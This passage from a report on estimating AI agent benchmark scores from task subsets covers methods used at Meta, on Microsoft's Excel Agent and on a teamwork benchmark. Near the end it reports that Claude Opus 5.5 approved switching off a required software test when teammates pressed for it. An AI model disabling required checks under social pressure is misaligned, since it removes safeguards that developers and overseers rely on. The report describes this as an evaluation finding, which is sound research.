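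Making harder tasks is also difficult. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Artificial Analysis reviewed a range of ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

OSWorld 2.0 still separates the models because its tasks are longer, though settings can change the size of the gap. On the 52-task subset at low effort, Astra scored 68.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 52.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Opus 5 on a different subset of tasks that work without internet access, using each model's best score at any effort. The gap is 16.1 points in the first comparison and 2.4 in the second, but both the tasks and the effort settings differ, so these results can't show how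 much of the change comes from the choice of subset.

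## Meta's analytics agent: one subset reused while the agent changes

Aggarwal and colleagues chose their subsets using results from at most nine agents. A company that tests its own agent every day has many more past results to use. An agent at Meta, studied by She and Lin, answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers repeatedly test it on a benchmark of 519 tasks as they change its models, prompts and tools, and each full run takes about three hours.

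Meta's analysts wrote the tasks, and an automated grader passes or fails each answer. She and Lin used 574 runs from 52 days, each with valid results on at least 80% of the tasks. They calibrated on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested on the 287 from the remaining 24 days.

### Four ways to run part of the benchmark

#### Random tasks and reused verdicts

The simplest method runs *k* random tasks and reports the share that the agent passes. She and Lin averaged its results over 20 draws.

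Another method skips tasks whose results rarely change and reuses their old verdicts. It skips a task if there are at least five results from the previous seven days and no more than a share ε of them differ from the majority. The task then gets the majority verdict. With ε = 0.10, for example, a task that the agent passed in 19 of 20 recent runs counts as a pass. The estimated score is the number of new and reused passes divided by 519. She and Lin updated the list of skipped tasks daily and tried values of ε from 0 to 0.30.

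#### A fixed subset spread over difficulty

To build a fixed subset, She and Lin fitted the one-parameter model from item response theory to the calibration runs and sorted the 519 tasks by difficulty. They cut the sorted list into *k* groups of nearly equal size and took the task closest to the median difficulty of each group. For a subset of 100, each group has five or six tasks. They used the same subset for every later run and weighted each task's result by its group's share of the benchmark.

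In the one-parameter model, tasks that more runs passed are easier. Sorting by task pass rate would therefore give almost the same subset.

The same model can also fill in the results of the tasks left out, as described earlier. With each of those tasks counted as its chance of a pass, the estimated score is

(tasks passed in the subset + sum of the chances on the other tasks)/519.

If an agent passes 120 of 200 tasks and its estimated chances of passing the other 319 add up to 215, its estimated score is 335/519, or 64.5%.

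She and Lin combined this with the weighted average, using a method from *tinyBenchmarks* (2024). The weighted average counts for a share λ of the final estimate and the filled-in score for the rest, where

λ = *b*²/(σ²/(4*k*) + *b*²).

Here *b* is the typical error of the filled-in score on earlier runs, and σ² is the average variance of task results within a run. With σ² = 0.17, *k* = 200 and a *b* of 1 percentage point, λ is 0.32, so the filled-in score gets about two-thirds of the weight. In practice the combination made little difference, with a score error of 1.40 points at 200 tasks, compared with 1.43 for the weighted average alone.

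#### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing chooses each task based on the agent's results so far. She and Lin adapted their procedure from *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025). The test begins with an estimated ability of 0 and runs the most informative task, the one that the agent has closest to a 50% chance of passing. A pass raises the ability estimate and a failure lowers it. The test then runs the most informative remaining task for the new estimate, and repeats this until it has run *k* tasks.

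The agent's pass rate on these tasks is a poor estimate of its full-set score, because stronger agents are given harder tasks. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) measured this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores on 20 adaptively chosen tasks were off by 13.2 points on average, compared with 7.3 for 20 random tasks. Estimating the full score with item response theory reduced the error for the adaptive tasks to 3.9 points. She and Lin likewise filled in the results of the tasks they did not run.

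The one-parameter model assumes that a better version of the agent is better at everything. She and Lin also tried a two-parameter model with several abilities, in which the chance of a pass is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … − β)).

Each θ is one of the agent's abilities, each α is how much the task depends on that ability, and β sets the task's difficulty. Suppose a task has α values of 2 and 0.5 and a β of 1. A version of the agent with abilities of 1 and 0 would pass it 73% of the time, while a version with abilities of 0 and 1 would pass it 38% of the time. The second version would do better on a task with the two α values swapped. The abilities have no names because they come from patterns in which tasks the same runs tend to pass.

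The test must now learn about several abilities at once. It keeps a matrix **I** of the information gathered so far and picks the task with the highest value of

*p*(1 − *p*) × **α**ᵀ**I**⁻¹**α**.

The inverse **I**⁻¹ gives higher values to tasks that depend on abilities the test has measured little so far. Suppose the test has 4 units of information about the first ability and 1 about the second, with no overlap. A task that depends only on the first ability (α₁ = 1) and that the agent has a 50% chance of passing gets a value of 0.25/4 = 0.06. A task that depends only on the second ability gets 0.25 if the agent has a 50% chance of passing, and 0.09 even if the chance is 90%. Statisticians call this rule D-optimal because it picks the task that most increases the determinant of **I**, which shrinks the range of plausible abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*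 (2026) uses a related rule that also starts from the inverse of the information matrix.

### How close each method came

The table gives the results on the 287 test runs. The number of tasks run varies when verdicts are reused, so the row for that method uses the values of ε that came closest to the table's task counts, with averages of 105, 201 and 299 tasks.

| Method | Error, 100 tasks | Error, 200 | Error, 300 | Rho, 100 tasks | Rho, 200 | Rho, 300 |
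|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.975 |
| Reused verdicts | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 | 0.904 | 0.963 | 0.984 |
| Fixed subset | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 | 0.923 | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.954 | 0.982 | 0.992 |

At 200 tasks, the fixed subset has an error of 1.40 points, 22% lower than random choice. Random choice needs about 260 tasks to match that, so careful selection saves about 60 tasks, or 12% of the benchmark. The best adaptive method saves about 130 tasks.

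#### The sampling formula predicts the random results

A developer could have predicted the errors of the random subsets without an experiment, because the standard error for a random subset of *k* tasks should be proportional to √((519 − *k*)/*k*). The predictions below use this formula to scale the error of 2.94 points observed at 100 tasks.

| Random tasks | Predicted error | Observed error |
|---|---|---|
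| 10 | 10.2 | 10.48 |
| 200 | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| 300 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| 400 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The predicted errors are slightly too high for the larger subsets, probably because some runs lacked valid results on some tasks. If the formula uses 485 tasks instead of 519, its predictions for subsets of 200, 300 and 400 tasks all match the observed errors to within 0.01 points.

The size of the error also roughly indicates the agent's score, which She and Lin do not report. If errors follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error. An error of 2.94 points at 100 tasks then implies a typical full-set score of about 78% or 22%, though 22% is less likely for an agent in wide use.

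#### Why reused verdicts give poor scores but good rankings

Reusing verdicts gave much larger score errors than choosing tasks at random, mainly because it rounds pass rates to 0% or 100%. With ε = 0.30, a task that the agent passes 75% of the time counts as a certain pass. If more tasks are rounded up than down, the estimated score is too high. Counting such a task as 0.75 of a pass would avoid much of this bias, but She and Lin tested only counting tasks as full passes or fails.

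Even tasks with identical results all week sometimes changed later. With ε = 0, the method skipped 18% of the tasks, about 95, and its score was still off by 0.81 points, a net change of about four tasks per run. Running 400 random tasks, slightly fewer than the method ran, gave a smaller error of 0.69 points.

The rankings are affected less because all runs on the same day reuse the same verdicts, so the error shifts their scores in the same direction. At about 300 tasks, reusing verdicts ranked the runs slightly better than the fixed subset did, although the score error was two and a half times as large. The savings may be smaller in real use. The replay had complete results for the previous week, but a task that a developer skips produces no new results, and after a few days it no longer has the five results it needs.

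#### When more complex methods did worse

Adaptive testing that models a single ability was less accurate than random choice on small budgets. With 50 tasks, its error was 6.46 points, compared with 4.41 for random choice and 2.81 for adaptive testing that models several abilities. The single-ability method keeps choosing tasks of similar difficulty, and if those tasks depend on different skills, they predict results on the remaining tasks poorly.

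Johnson and Helm had better results with adaptive testing when running only a few tasks. They estimated each agent's score using data only from agents built on other model families. With 20 tasks, choosing adaptively instead of at random reduced the error of their item response model from 4.8 to 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and from 5.2 to 3.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Agents on public leaderboards differ widely in overall ability, which may explain why adaptive testing worked better there than on successive versions of one agent.

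With very few tasks, the estimates also rely heavily on earlier runs. Johnson and Helm found that guessing the average score of the other agents gave an error of 13.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 44.2 points when using the result of a single random task. The paper by She and Lin does not report how well guessing the average would do. Versions of one agent may score so similarly that it would do nearly as well as a 10-task adaptive test, which had an error of 5.07 points.

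The best adaptive method's advantage may come partly from its model rather than from how it chooses tasks. She and Lin used several abilities to fill in results after adaptive testing, but only one for the difficulty-based subset. Using several with that subset might reduce its error without making the test adaptive.

She and Lin used the several-ability model with two other kinds of fixed subset, which were less accurate. They grouped tasks either by which runs passed them or by their fitted α and β values, then took the most central task from each group. Grouping by past results worked well for small subsets, with an error of 2.77 points at 50 tasks, compared with 3.28 for the difficulty-based subset. At 200 tasks, both kinds were worse than random choice, with errors of 2.12 and 2.07 points.

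Grouping by fitted values had worked well in *tinyBenchmarks*. She and Lin suggest that runs of one agent contain too few distinct patterns to fit the values reliably. They also point out that 100 tasks are 19% of their benchmark but less than 1% of MMLU. Random choice is already accurate at 19%, which leaves little room for improvement.

### The same idea on coding agents

Another group, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, tested a similar way of choosing tasks for coding agents in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026). They used stratified sampling, grouping tasks by how many earlier runs had passed them. They always used results from earlier runs to choose the tasks and tested the subsets on later runs. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for subsets with 10% of the tasks.

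| What changed between runs | Random | Grouped by past passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Model or settings | 7.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Scaffold | 7.2 points | 4.2 points |

Grouping reduced the error by 32% to 51%, more than the 22% at Meta. Individual task results may have been harder to predict at Meta, where about half the tasks failed to qualify for reuse even when up to 10% of a task's results from the past week could differ from the majority. Grouping the coding tasks by repository instead of this way hardly helped when the model or scaffold changed.

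Ayyad and colleagues also report the largest errors, which She and Lin do not. When the model or settings changed, a typical 10% subset chosen from tasks grouped by past passes was off by 9.6 points on its worst later run, and one subset in 20 was off by at least 15.9 points. Choosing the tasks in each group where the agent's behavior had been most typical reduced the largest error to 8.6 points. These subsets had only 25 tasks, so a 200-task subset should have smaller errors. If the errors of Meta's 200-task subset are roughly normal, about one run in 20 would be off by more than 3.4 points.

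### Why Meta deployed the fixed subset

Meta deployed difficulty-based fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tasks, and its developers choose the size they need. At 200 tasks, the best adaptive method is 0.37 points more accurate, or about two tasks out of 519. She and Lin judged that the simplicity of a fixed subset outweighed this difference.

The main practical problem with adaptive testing is that each result determines the next task, while Meta's system runs tasks in parallel. If a task took five minutes, running 200 one after another would take almost 17 hours, compared with three hours for the full run. The system would also have to update each run's estimated abilities after every task. Choosing tasks in batches would be faster, but the reported accuracy is for choosing them one at a time.

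With a fixed subset, developers know the workload in advance and can see which task results changed between versions of the agent. Adaptive testing may give two versions different tasks, which makes their failures harder to compare. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same trade-off for language models, where a fixed subset is ready to use immediately but some of its items may provide little information about a particular model.

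### Five other families of agents

She and Lin then used the same subsets to test five other families of agents with different scaffolds, tools and model configurations, without adjusting the task difficulties or the scoring method. Across these agents' 299 runs, the 200-task subset had an error of 1.47 points, close to its 1.40 on the original agent, while random choice had an error of 1.86. The chosen subsets had lower error than random choice at 11 of the 12 sizes tested, all except 350 tasks.

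| Family | Runs | Error, random 200 | Error, fixed 200 | Rho, random 200 | Rho, fixed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 1.97 | 1.67 | 0.622 | 0.506 |
| B | 146 | 1.81 | 1.46 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| C | 56 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 0.881 | 0.928 |
| D | 34 | 2.05 | 1.67 | 0.940 | 0.977 |
| E | 12 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 0.894 | 0.881 |

The fixed subset estimated scores better than random choice in four of the five families, but ranked runs better in only three. In family A, its score error was smaller but its rank correlation was lower. Random subsets also ranked this family's runs poorly, probably because the runs had similar scores. A developer deciding between two versions of one agent may face the same difficulty, which the rank correlation of 0.96 over all five families does not show.

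She and Lin conclude that the calibration captured how hard the tasks are for agents in general. This is good evidence that a subset can work with new scaffolds, but all the agents ran the same benchmark at the same company. She and Lin did not test whether reused verdicts or adaptive testing would transfer as well.

### One day of calibration data

The fixed subset can be built from few past runs. She and Lin rebuilt it ten times, using calibration periods of different lengths that all ended on day 28, and tested each version on the same 287 later runs. When built from only the last day's 14 runs, the 200-task subset had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as with all 287.

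With 14 runs, a task can have only 15 possible pass counts, so many of the 519 tasks must tie. The subset still worked, which suggests that roughly dividing tasks into easy, medium and hard provides most of the benefit. The method is therefore also practical for teams with few past runs. Ayyad and colleagues recommend at least three past runs for their own method, though it can start with one.

The ten versions also show how much luck there is in any one subset.

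| Tasks | Random | Fixed, average of ten | Fixed, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.39 | 2.04 to 2.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.47 | 1.35 to 1.59 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.93 to 1.35 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.56 |

All ten versions beat the average random subset at 200 and 400 tasks, and nine of the ten did at 100 and at 300. At 200 tasks, the average error was 1.47 points, which a random subset would need about 50 more tasks to match. For the version built from all 287 runs, the equivalent figure was 60.

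She and Lin think that short histories worked partly because the agent was already mature and changed little from day to day. The test period was also only 24 days. A subset could become outdated sooner if the agent is new or gets a much stronger model, and Microsoft's subset for its Excel agent did lose accuracy over time. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after major changes to the agent or lasting shifts in the results of individual tasks. They also recommend running the full benchmark periodically and comparing its score with the subset's estimate.

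### Catching a change that breaks the agent

Developers rerun a benchmark largely to catch regressions, which are changes that make the agent worse, but She and Lin did not test how many regressions a subset would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. A subset with a low average score error could still miss a regression that affects only a few tasks.

Suppose a change breaks three of the 519 tasks. If the three are effectively random, a 200-task subset has a 23% chance of containing none of them. In that case, developers using a fixed subset would miss the problem until they next ran the full benchmark. If they drew a new random subset for each run, the chance of missing all three tasks five runs in a row would be less than 0.1%, but they could no longer compare versions directly. They could compromise by keeping the fixed subset and adding a few different tasks in each run.

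Even when the subset includes a task that the change broke, a single failure may be bad luck. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) argue that single tasks give too little information about regressions, while an overall score doesn't show which behaviour got worse. They group similar tasks on which the agent had consistent results, run a few from each group after a change, and use the agent's logs to rank the groups by how likely they are to have regressed. On coding tasks, checking the groups in this order found the affected ones earlier than checking them in random order. A team using Meta's method could also compare results by group, but Meta's subset covers different levels of difficulty and may leave out whole kinds of task.

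## Microsoft's Excel Agent and a teamwork benchmark: covering every kind of task

A subset can match an agent's total score closely while leaving out whole kinds of tasks. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's tasks involve charts, and a subset represents the other 97% perfectly but contains no chart tasks. Its score will be within 3 points of the full-set score, so the omission barely affects the score error or the rank correlation. But a developer who relies on that subset won't notice if a change to the agent breaks every chart.

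Microsoft's Excel Agent carries out spreadsheet work from written instructions. The team regularly changes the agent's model, instructions, tools and safety checks, and each resulting configuration needs a score, but the full benchmark is too expensive to run after every change. In *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) estimated that one full run with a new model took about four hours and cost roughly $1,000 in tokens at retail prices. Vasilescu and colleagues looked for subsets of 7 to 30 tasks that would predict the full score and still cover many kinds of spreadsheet work.

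### Sorting spreadsheet tasks into kinds

To measure coverage, they used a taxonomy, a fixed list of 15 dimensions along which spreadsheet tasks differ. The dimensions describe the table, the workbook that contains it, and the instruction.

| Part of the task | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Table | Size, vocabulary, header type, layout, data types, cleanliness, language |
| Workbook | Size, structural complexity, subject |
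| Instruction | Clarity, operations, task type, difficulty, abilities required |

For example, in one task, the agent must split a sheet into two new ones, one for rows with positive values and one for rows with negative values. The table has 5,208 rows and five columns. The instruction has the top rating for clarity, the operations include removing and splitting, and the abilities include writing formulas and automating work.

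Vasilescu and colleagues alternated between two ways of finding dimensions. They took candidates from published spreadsheet benchmarks and tried them on real tasks, dropping file format because nearly every task used the same one. They also read tasks to find differences their list lacked, and added cleanliness after repeatedly seeing tables with missing values. They stopped when they could classify every task on every dimension.

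A script recorded measurable properties, such as the number of rows. For properties that require judgement, the language model GPT-4.1 chose from a fixed list of labels or gave a rating. One author checked a sample by hand, and another reviewed the disagreements. Some tasks fit more than one label, such as highlighting the best value in each row, which is both a comparison and a formatting task. GPT-4.1 also tended to label tasks that fit nowhere else as formula work. The authors did not calculate how often people and the model agreed.

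A random subset can miss rare kinds of task. SpreadsheetBench, a public benchmark of 912 tasks taken from online forums, has over 400 tasks labeled as formula tasks but only a handful labeled as grouping data into categories. If a kind has five tasks, a random subset of ten has only a 5% chance of including any of them, and a subset of 30 has a 15% chance. The subset of ten would include more than four formula tasks on average.

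### Using variety to break near-ties

The method is a form of greedy selection. To judge a candidate task, it adds the task to the subset and uses ridge regression to predict the full-set scores of past configurations. It fits the regression to four-fifths of the configurations and predicts the remaining fifth, rotating until every configuration has a prediction. The usual greedy rule would keep the task that gives the highest R-squared.

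Vasilescu and colleagues added a tolerance band, ε. The method picks the task that adds the most variety from those whose R-squared is within ε of the best. With ε = 0, this is ordinary greedy selection, and a larger ε gives more weight to variety.

The variety score is the average of a coverage score for each dimension. Vasilescu and colleagues used every dimension except cleanliness, which they could not measure reliably. Each coverage score runs from 0 to 1, and its formula depends on the kind of property:

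- For a number, such as table size, it is the range of values in the subset divided by the range in the full set.
- For a property with one label per task, such as header type, it is −Σ*p* log *p*/log *k*, where *p* is the share of the subset with each label and *k* is the number of labels in the full set. This is 0 if all the tasks have the same label and 1 if every label is equally common.
- For a property with several labels per task, such as the abilities required, it is the number of labels in the subset divided by the number in the full set.

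Suppose a subset already has two tasks with simple headers, one with 20 rows and one with 520, and together they require two of the eight abilities. In the full set, tasks have 10 to 1,010 rows and either simple or complex headers. The table compares three candidates for the next task, considering only header type, row count and required abilities.

| Candidate | R-squared if added | Rows | Header | New abilities | Variety if added |
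|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 300 | Simple | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.59 | 820 | Complex | 1 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.54 | 1,010 | Complex | 2 | 0.80 |

Adding B would give a range of 800 rows out of 1,000, or 0.80. Two simple headers and one complex one give 0.92, and three of the eight abilities give 0.375, so the average of the three is 0.70. Ordinary greedy selection would choose A. With ε = 0.05, a task needs an R-squared of at least 0.57 to qualify. Only A and B do, and the method chooses B. With ε = 0.10, it would choose C.

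The variety score is a rough measure, because a subset with one tiny table and one huge one gets the full score for table size even if it has no tables in between.

### Ten tasks chosen from complete records

The main data covered 67 configurations and 869 tasks, but many results were missing because some runs covered only part of the benchmark. The method filled each gap with the task's average result. To check that the filled-in values had not produced the findings, Vasilescu and colleagues also used a smaller set of 99 runs with results on all of the same 715 tasks. They removed 120 tasks with the same result in every run and chose from the other 595.

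They tested the subsets on held-out runs in three ways. In the shuffled test, they split the runs at random into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. In the other two, they sorted the runs by date and predicted later runs from either all the earlier ones or only the most recent ones. They chose the subset again each time. The table gives the R-squared for ten tasks from the complete records.

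| How the ten tasks were chosen | Variety | Shuffled | Later runs, from all earlier ones | Later runs, from recent ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.649 | 0.689 | 0.379 | 0.472 |
| Greedy with variety, ε = 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.731 | 0.493 | 0.496 |
| Greedy with variety, ε = 0.10 | 0.820 | 0.693 | 0.482 | 0.479 |
| Random within the band, ε = 0.05 | 0.588 | 0.626 | 0.275 | 0.324 |
| Random within the band, ε = 0.10 | 0.485 | 0.569 | 0.277 | 0.225 |
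| Random | 0.490 | 0.567 | 0.301 | 0.338 |
| Random, spread over the taxonomy | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Variety only | 0.820 | 0.490 | −0.014 | 0.067 |

With ε = 0.05, variety rose from 0.649 to 0.815, almost as high as selecting for variety alone. Prediction improved in all three tests. In the shuffled test, the typical error was about 21% smaller than with random tasks, compared with 15% smaller for ordinary greedy selection.

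The subset chosen only for variety gave the worst predictions in every test, and random tasks spread over the taxonomy predicted later runs less accurately than plain random ones. A varied subset can still predict poorly because an unusual task may not help much in predicting how the agent will do on the rest.

Choosing at random among the nearly tied tasks made predictions worse than ordinary greedy selection, whereas choosing for variety made them better. Vasilescu and colleagues conclude that the taxonomy itself helps, and that the improvement doesn't come just from following the calibration scores less closely. They suggest that greedy selection fits patterns in the past results that don't carry over to other configurations, and that breaking near-ties by variety partly corrects this.

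The evidence for better prediction is weaker than the evidence for better coverage. When Vasilescu and colleagues compared ε = 0.10 with ε = 0 for subsets of six sizes in all three tests, variety rose in all 18 comparisons, but R-squared rose in only 13. On the data with gaps, choosing tasks at random within the band predicted slightly better in one test than choosing them for variety (R-squared of 0.401 versus 0.396). The 99 complete runs came from only 46 configurations, so repeated runs of one configuration could fall on both sides of the shuffled split, which makes prediction easier.

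Variety helped most with small subsets of 7 or 10 tasks. With 20 or 30 tasks, the width of the band mattered much less, probably because a larger subset can predict the score well even without careful selection.

### Poor predictions for later configurations

The results were much worse on the data with gaps. The table gives the R-squared for ten tasks in four cases that Vasilescu and colleagues reported. To be included, a configuration needed results on at least the listed share of tasks.

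| Test | Results required | ε = 0 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 1% | −0.157 | 0.059 |
| Shuffled | 5% | 0.050 | 0.159 |
| Later, from all earlier ones | 5% | −0.253 | −0.316 |
| Later, from recent ones | 5% | −1.242 | −0.277 |

In both tests on later configurations, guessing their average score for each one would have been more accurate than predicting from the subset. An R-squared of −1.242 means that the typical error is 1.5 times the standard deviation of the scores. Choosing varied tasks reduced the error in three of the four cases and increased it slightly in the other.

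Vasilescu and colleagues attribute the failures partly to changes in the agent over time and partly to the small, incomplete data. The missing results may matter more. A configuration with results on 1% of 869 tasks has a "full-set" score based on about nine tasks, which no subset could predict reliably. Two configurations may also have different scores just because they ran different tasks. On the complete records, ten tasks predicted later runs moderately well, with an R-squared of almost 0.5. Those runs may have been easier to predict for other reasons, so this comparison can't separate the two causes.

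A negative R-squared also doesn't indicate whether the subset ranked the later configurations correctly, as Ndzomga's results on Online Mind2Web showed. Vasilescu and colleagues intended their subsets for comparing configurations but did not report rank correlations or score errors in percentage points, which they acknowledge may be more informative than R-squared.

#### When to trust the subset

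Vasilescu and colleagues recommend the subset for comparing configurations from the same period, such as release candidates built on the same model. They advise against using it as a fixed substitute for the full benchmark and recommend reselecting the tasks as the configurations change. They suggest a band of 0.05 to 0.10. On the main data, variety rose little beyond a band of 0.1 to 0.2, and predictions got worse beyond 0.2 to 0.3.

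Even for configurations from the same period, ten tasks give only a rough comparison. An R-squared of 0.731 means the typical error is about half the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation were 5 points, predictions would typically be off by 2.6 points, too much to tell two similar release candidates apart.

Running only ten of the roughly one thousand tasks could save a lot of money, since it would cost about $10 if all tasks cost the same. However, the logs did not record token use, and tasks that add variety could cost more than average, because very large workbooks and tasks with many steps can both raise the variety score. Vasilescu and colleagues therefore claim only a reduction in the number of tasks, and suggest that future work set the budget in tokens or minutes.

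### Five tasks for each part of teamwork

Covering every kind of task is easier when a benchmark is already divided into equal parts. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 240 tasks that test how well an agent works in a team, with 30 tasks for each of eight dimensions of teamwork, such as resisting unsafe pressure, sharing information and taking initiative. In each task, a scripted teammate creates a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score. The model's total score is the average of its eight dimension scores.

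A full evaluation runs each task five times: once alone, once with a well-behaved teammate and three times with the problem. Costs across models ranged from $1.80 to $662, with GPT-6 Astra at high effort the most expensive. For developers who need a cheaper check, Wu and colleagues chose a Lite subset of 40 tasks, five per dimension, which requires 17% of the runs. Within each dimension, a greedy search added the tasks that best reproduced the full score.

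Wu and colleagues had results for 19 models in 25 configurations.

| Comparison with the full benchmark | Kendall's tau | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lite, same 25 configurations used to choose it | 0.94 | 2.5 points |
| Lite method, held-out configurations | 0.89 | 3.3 points |
| Random subsets of the same size | 0.88 | 3.5 points |

For the held-out test, Wu and colleagues chose the tasks using half of the configurations and scored the other half, repeating this 40 times. Careful selection improved on random choice by only 0.01 in tau and 0.2 points in score. They conclude that any balanced subset of this size keeps the configurations in mostly the same order. They did not report results for unbalanced subsets, so the test does not show how much balance helped.

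The largest difference between a Lite score and a full score was 11.1 points. This may be because the score leaves out tasks that a model can't solve alone. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 129 of the 240 tasks, so in some dimensions its Lite score could depend on only one or two tasks.

Lite is also too small to distinguish the top models. At default effort, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.6% on the full benchmark, GPT-6 Astra 76.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol 74.5%. These scores differ by less than the Lite subset's average error, and even the full-benchmark scores have 95% intervals of about ±3.5 points. Wu and colleagues keep the full set as the standard for their leaderboard.

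### Does coverage cost accuracy?

Whether broader coverage makes scores less accurate depends largely on how the developer calculates them. The teamwork benchmark gives its eight dimensions equal weight, so a subset with five tasks from each keeps the same balance. Microsoft's benchmark counts every task equally, so a varied subset overweights rare tasks and underweights common ones, though ridge regression can correct for this.

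A plain average has no such correction. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) tested this on single-inference benchmarks with 66 language models. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each question as a list of numbers, then looked for the largest set in which no two questions were too similar. This spread the subset over more subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, maths and physics fell from 24% of the questions to 13%, while biology and health rose from 12% to 21%. The table compares these subsets with random ones of the same size.

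| Benchmark | Questions kept | Rho, spread out | Rho, random | Error, spread out | Error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 points | 3.0 points |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |

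Spreading out the questions hardly affected the ranking but made the score error 1.6 to 3 times as large. Changing the mix of subjects also changed how hard the subset was, which moved many models' scores in the same direction.

A developer can undo part of this shift by weighting each kind of task by its share of the full set, much as She and Lin weighted the difficulty groups in Meta's subset. The weighted score is still less precise if the subset has too many tasks of the rare kinds. Suppose a large benchmark has 90% of its tasks of one kind and 10% of another, and an agent passes 60% of each. Drawing 45 tasks from the common kind and 5 from the rare one gives a standard error of 6.9 points. Drawing 25 from each raises it to 8.9 points, because the common kind makes up most of the score and is now measured with fewer tasks. Including some tasks of every kind therefore reduces precision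 only a little, but giving every kind an equal share can reduce it more.

Coverage does not always increase the error. In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) chose questions that together activated as many different parts of one language model as possible. They tested subsets of 100 questions from each of four benchmarks on 17 models. The subsets ranked the models better than random questions did on all four benchmarks. Their score error was lower than that of random questions on three benchmarks but higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it was 4.1 points compared with 2.9 for random questions.

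### What a matching total can hide

Two agent configurations can have the same total score but be good at different kinds of task. In an example based on one by Vasilescu and colleagues, a benchmark has 700 formula tasks and 300 data-cleaning tasks. One configuration passes 600 of the formula tasks and 50 of the cleaning tasks. Another passes 360 and 290. Both score 65%, but a company with messy data should choose the second. A subset that gives both configurations 65% estimates their totals perfectly but doesn't show this difference.

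The leaders of the teamwork benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, have a similar split. They are 0.1 points apart overall, but Astra passes 94% of the tests of keeping a team on track compared with Argon's 67%, while Argon passes 98% of the tests of taking over from a weaker model compared with Astra's 84%. Argon would lead by 4 points on a subset that left out the tasks on keeping the team on track, and Astra would lead by about 2 on one that left out the takeover tasks.

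A subset with a few tasks of each kind protects the total from such shifts, but it can't measure each kind accurately. Suppose an agent always passes two-thirds of the 30 tasks in a dimension and always fails the rest. Its score on five of those tasks, chosen at random, would have a standard error of about 20 points. Comparing agents on one kind of work requires running more tasks of that kind.

Coverage matters most for tasks that nearly every agent passes. Wu and colleagues found 28 tasks that at least 95% of the configurations passed, and 26 of them test whether the model resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. These tasks barely distinguish between agents, so a method that selects only for differences would tend to drop them. They are still worth running because a later version of an agent might start to fail them. Kjorvezir and colleagues similarly warn that heavy cuts can remove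 rare but important abilities, especially in safety testing.

The Microsoft method has this weakness despite its emphasis on variety. Before choosing a subset, it removes tasks that had the same result in every past run, so no subset can include a task that every earlier configuration passed. A developer could add a few of these tasks back as a separate check for regressions, without counting them in the predicted score.

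The variety score also weights all dimensions equally. A team building chart features would want more chart tasks, and Vasilescu and colleagues suggest weighting the dimensions by what users ask for or where the agent often fails. Such weighting changes which of the nearly tied tasks the method picks, but not which tasks count as nearly tied.

No subset can cover work that the full benchmark leaves out. Almost all of SpreadsheetBench's instructions are clear, for example, so even the full set hardly tests how an agent handles vague ones. Teams at Microsoft compared their benchmarks with records of real use to find such gaps. Wu and colleagues found another gap by making teams larger. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to approve switching off a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. The teamwork benchmark's 240 tasks each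 have only one scripted teammate who creates a problem, so running them all would not have revealed this effect.

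## PACE: predicting agent scores from single-inference questions

All the methods so far, even PaperBench Code-Dev with its shortened tasks, run the agent on at least part of the benchmark. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's score without running any agent tasks. The model answers 100 questions from ordinary single-inference benchmarks, and a regression converts the answers into an estimated agent score.

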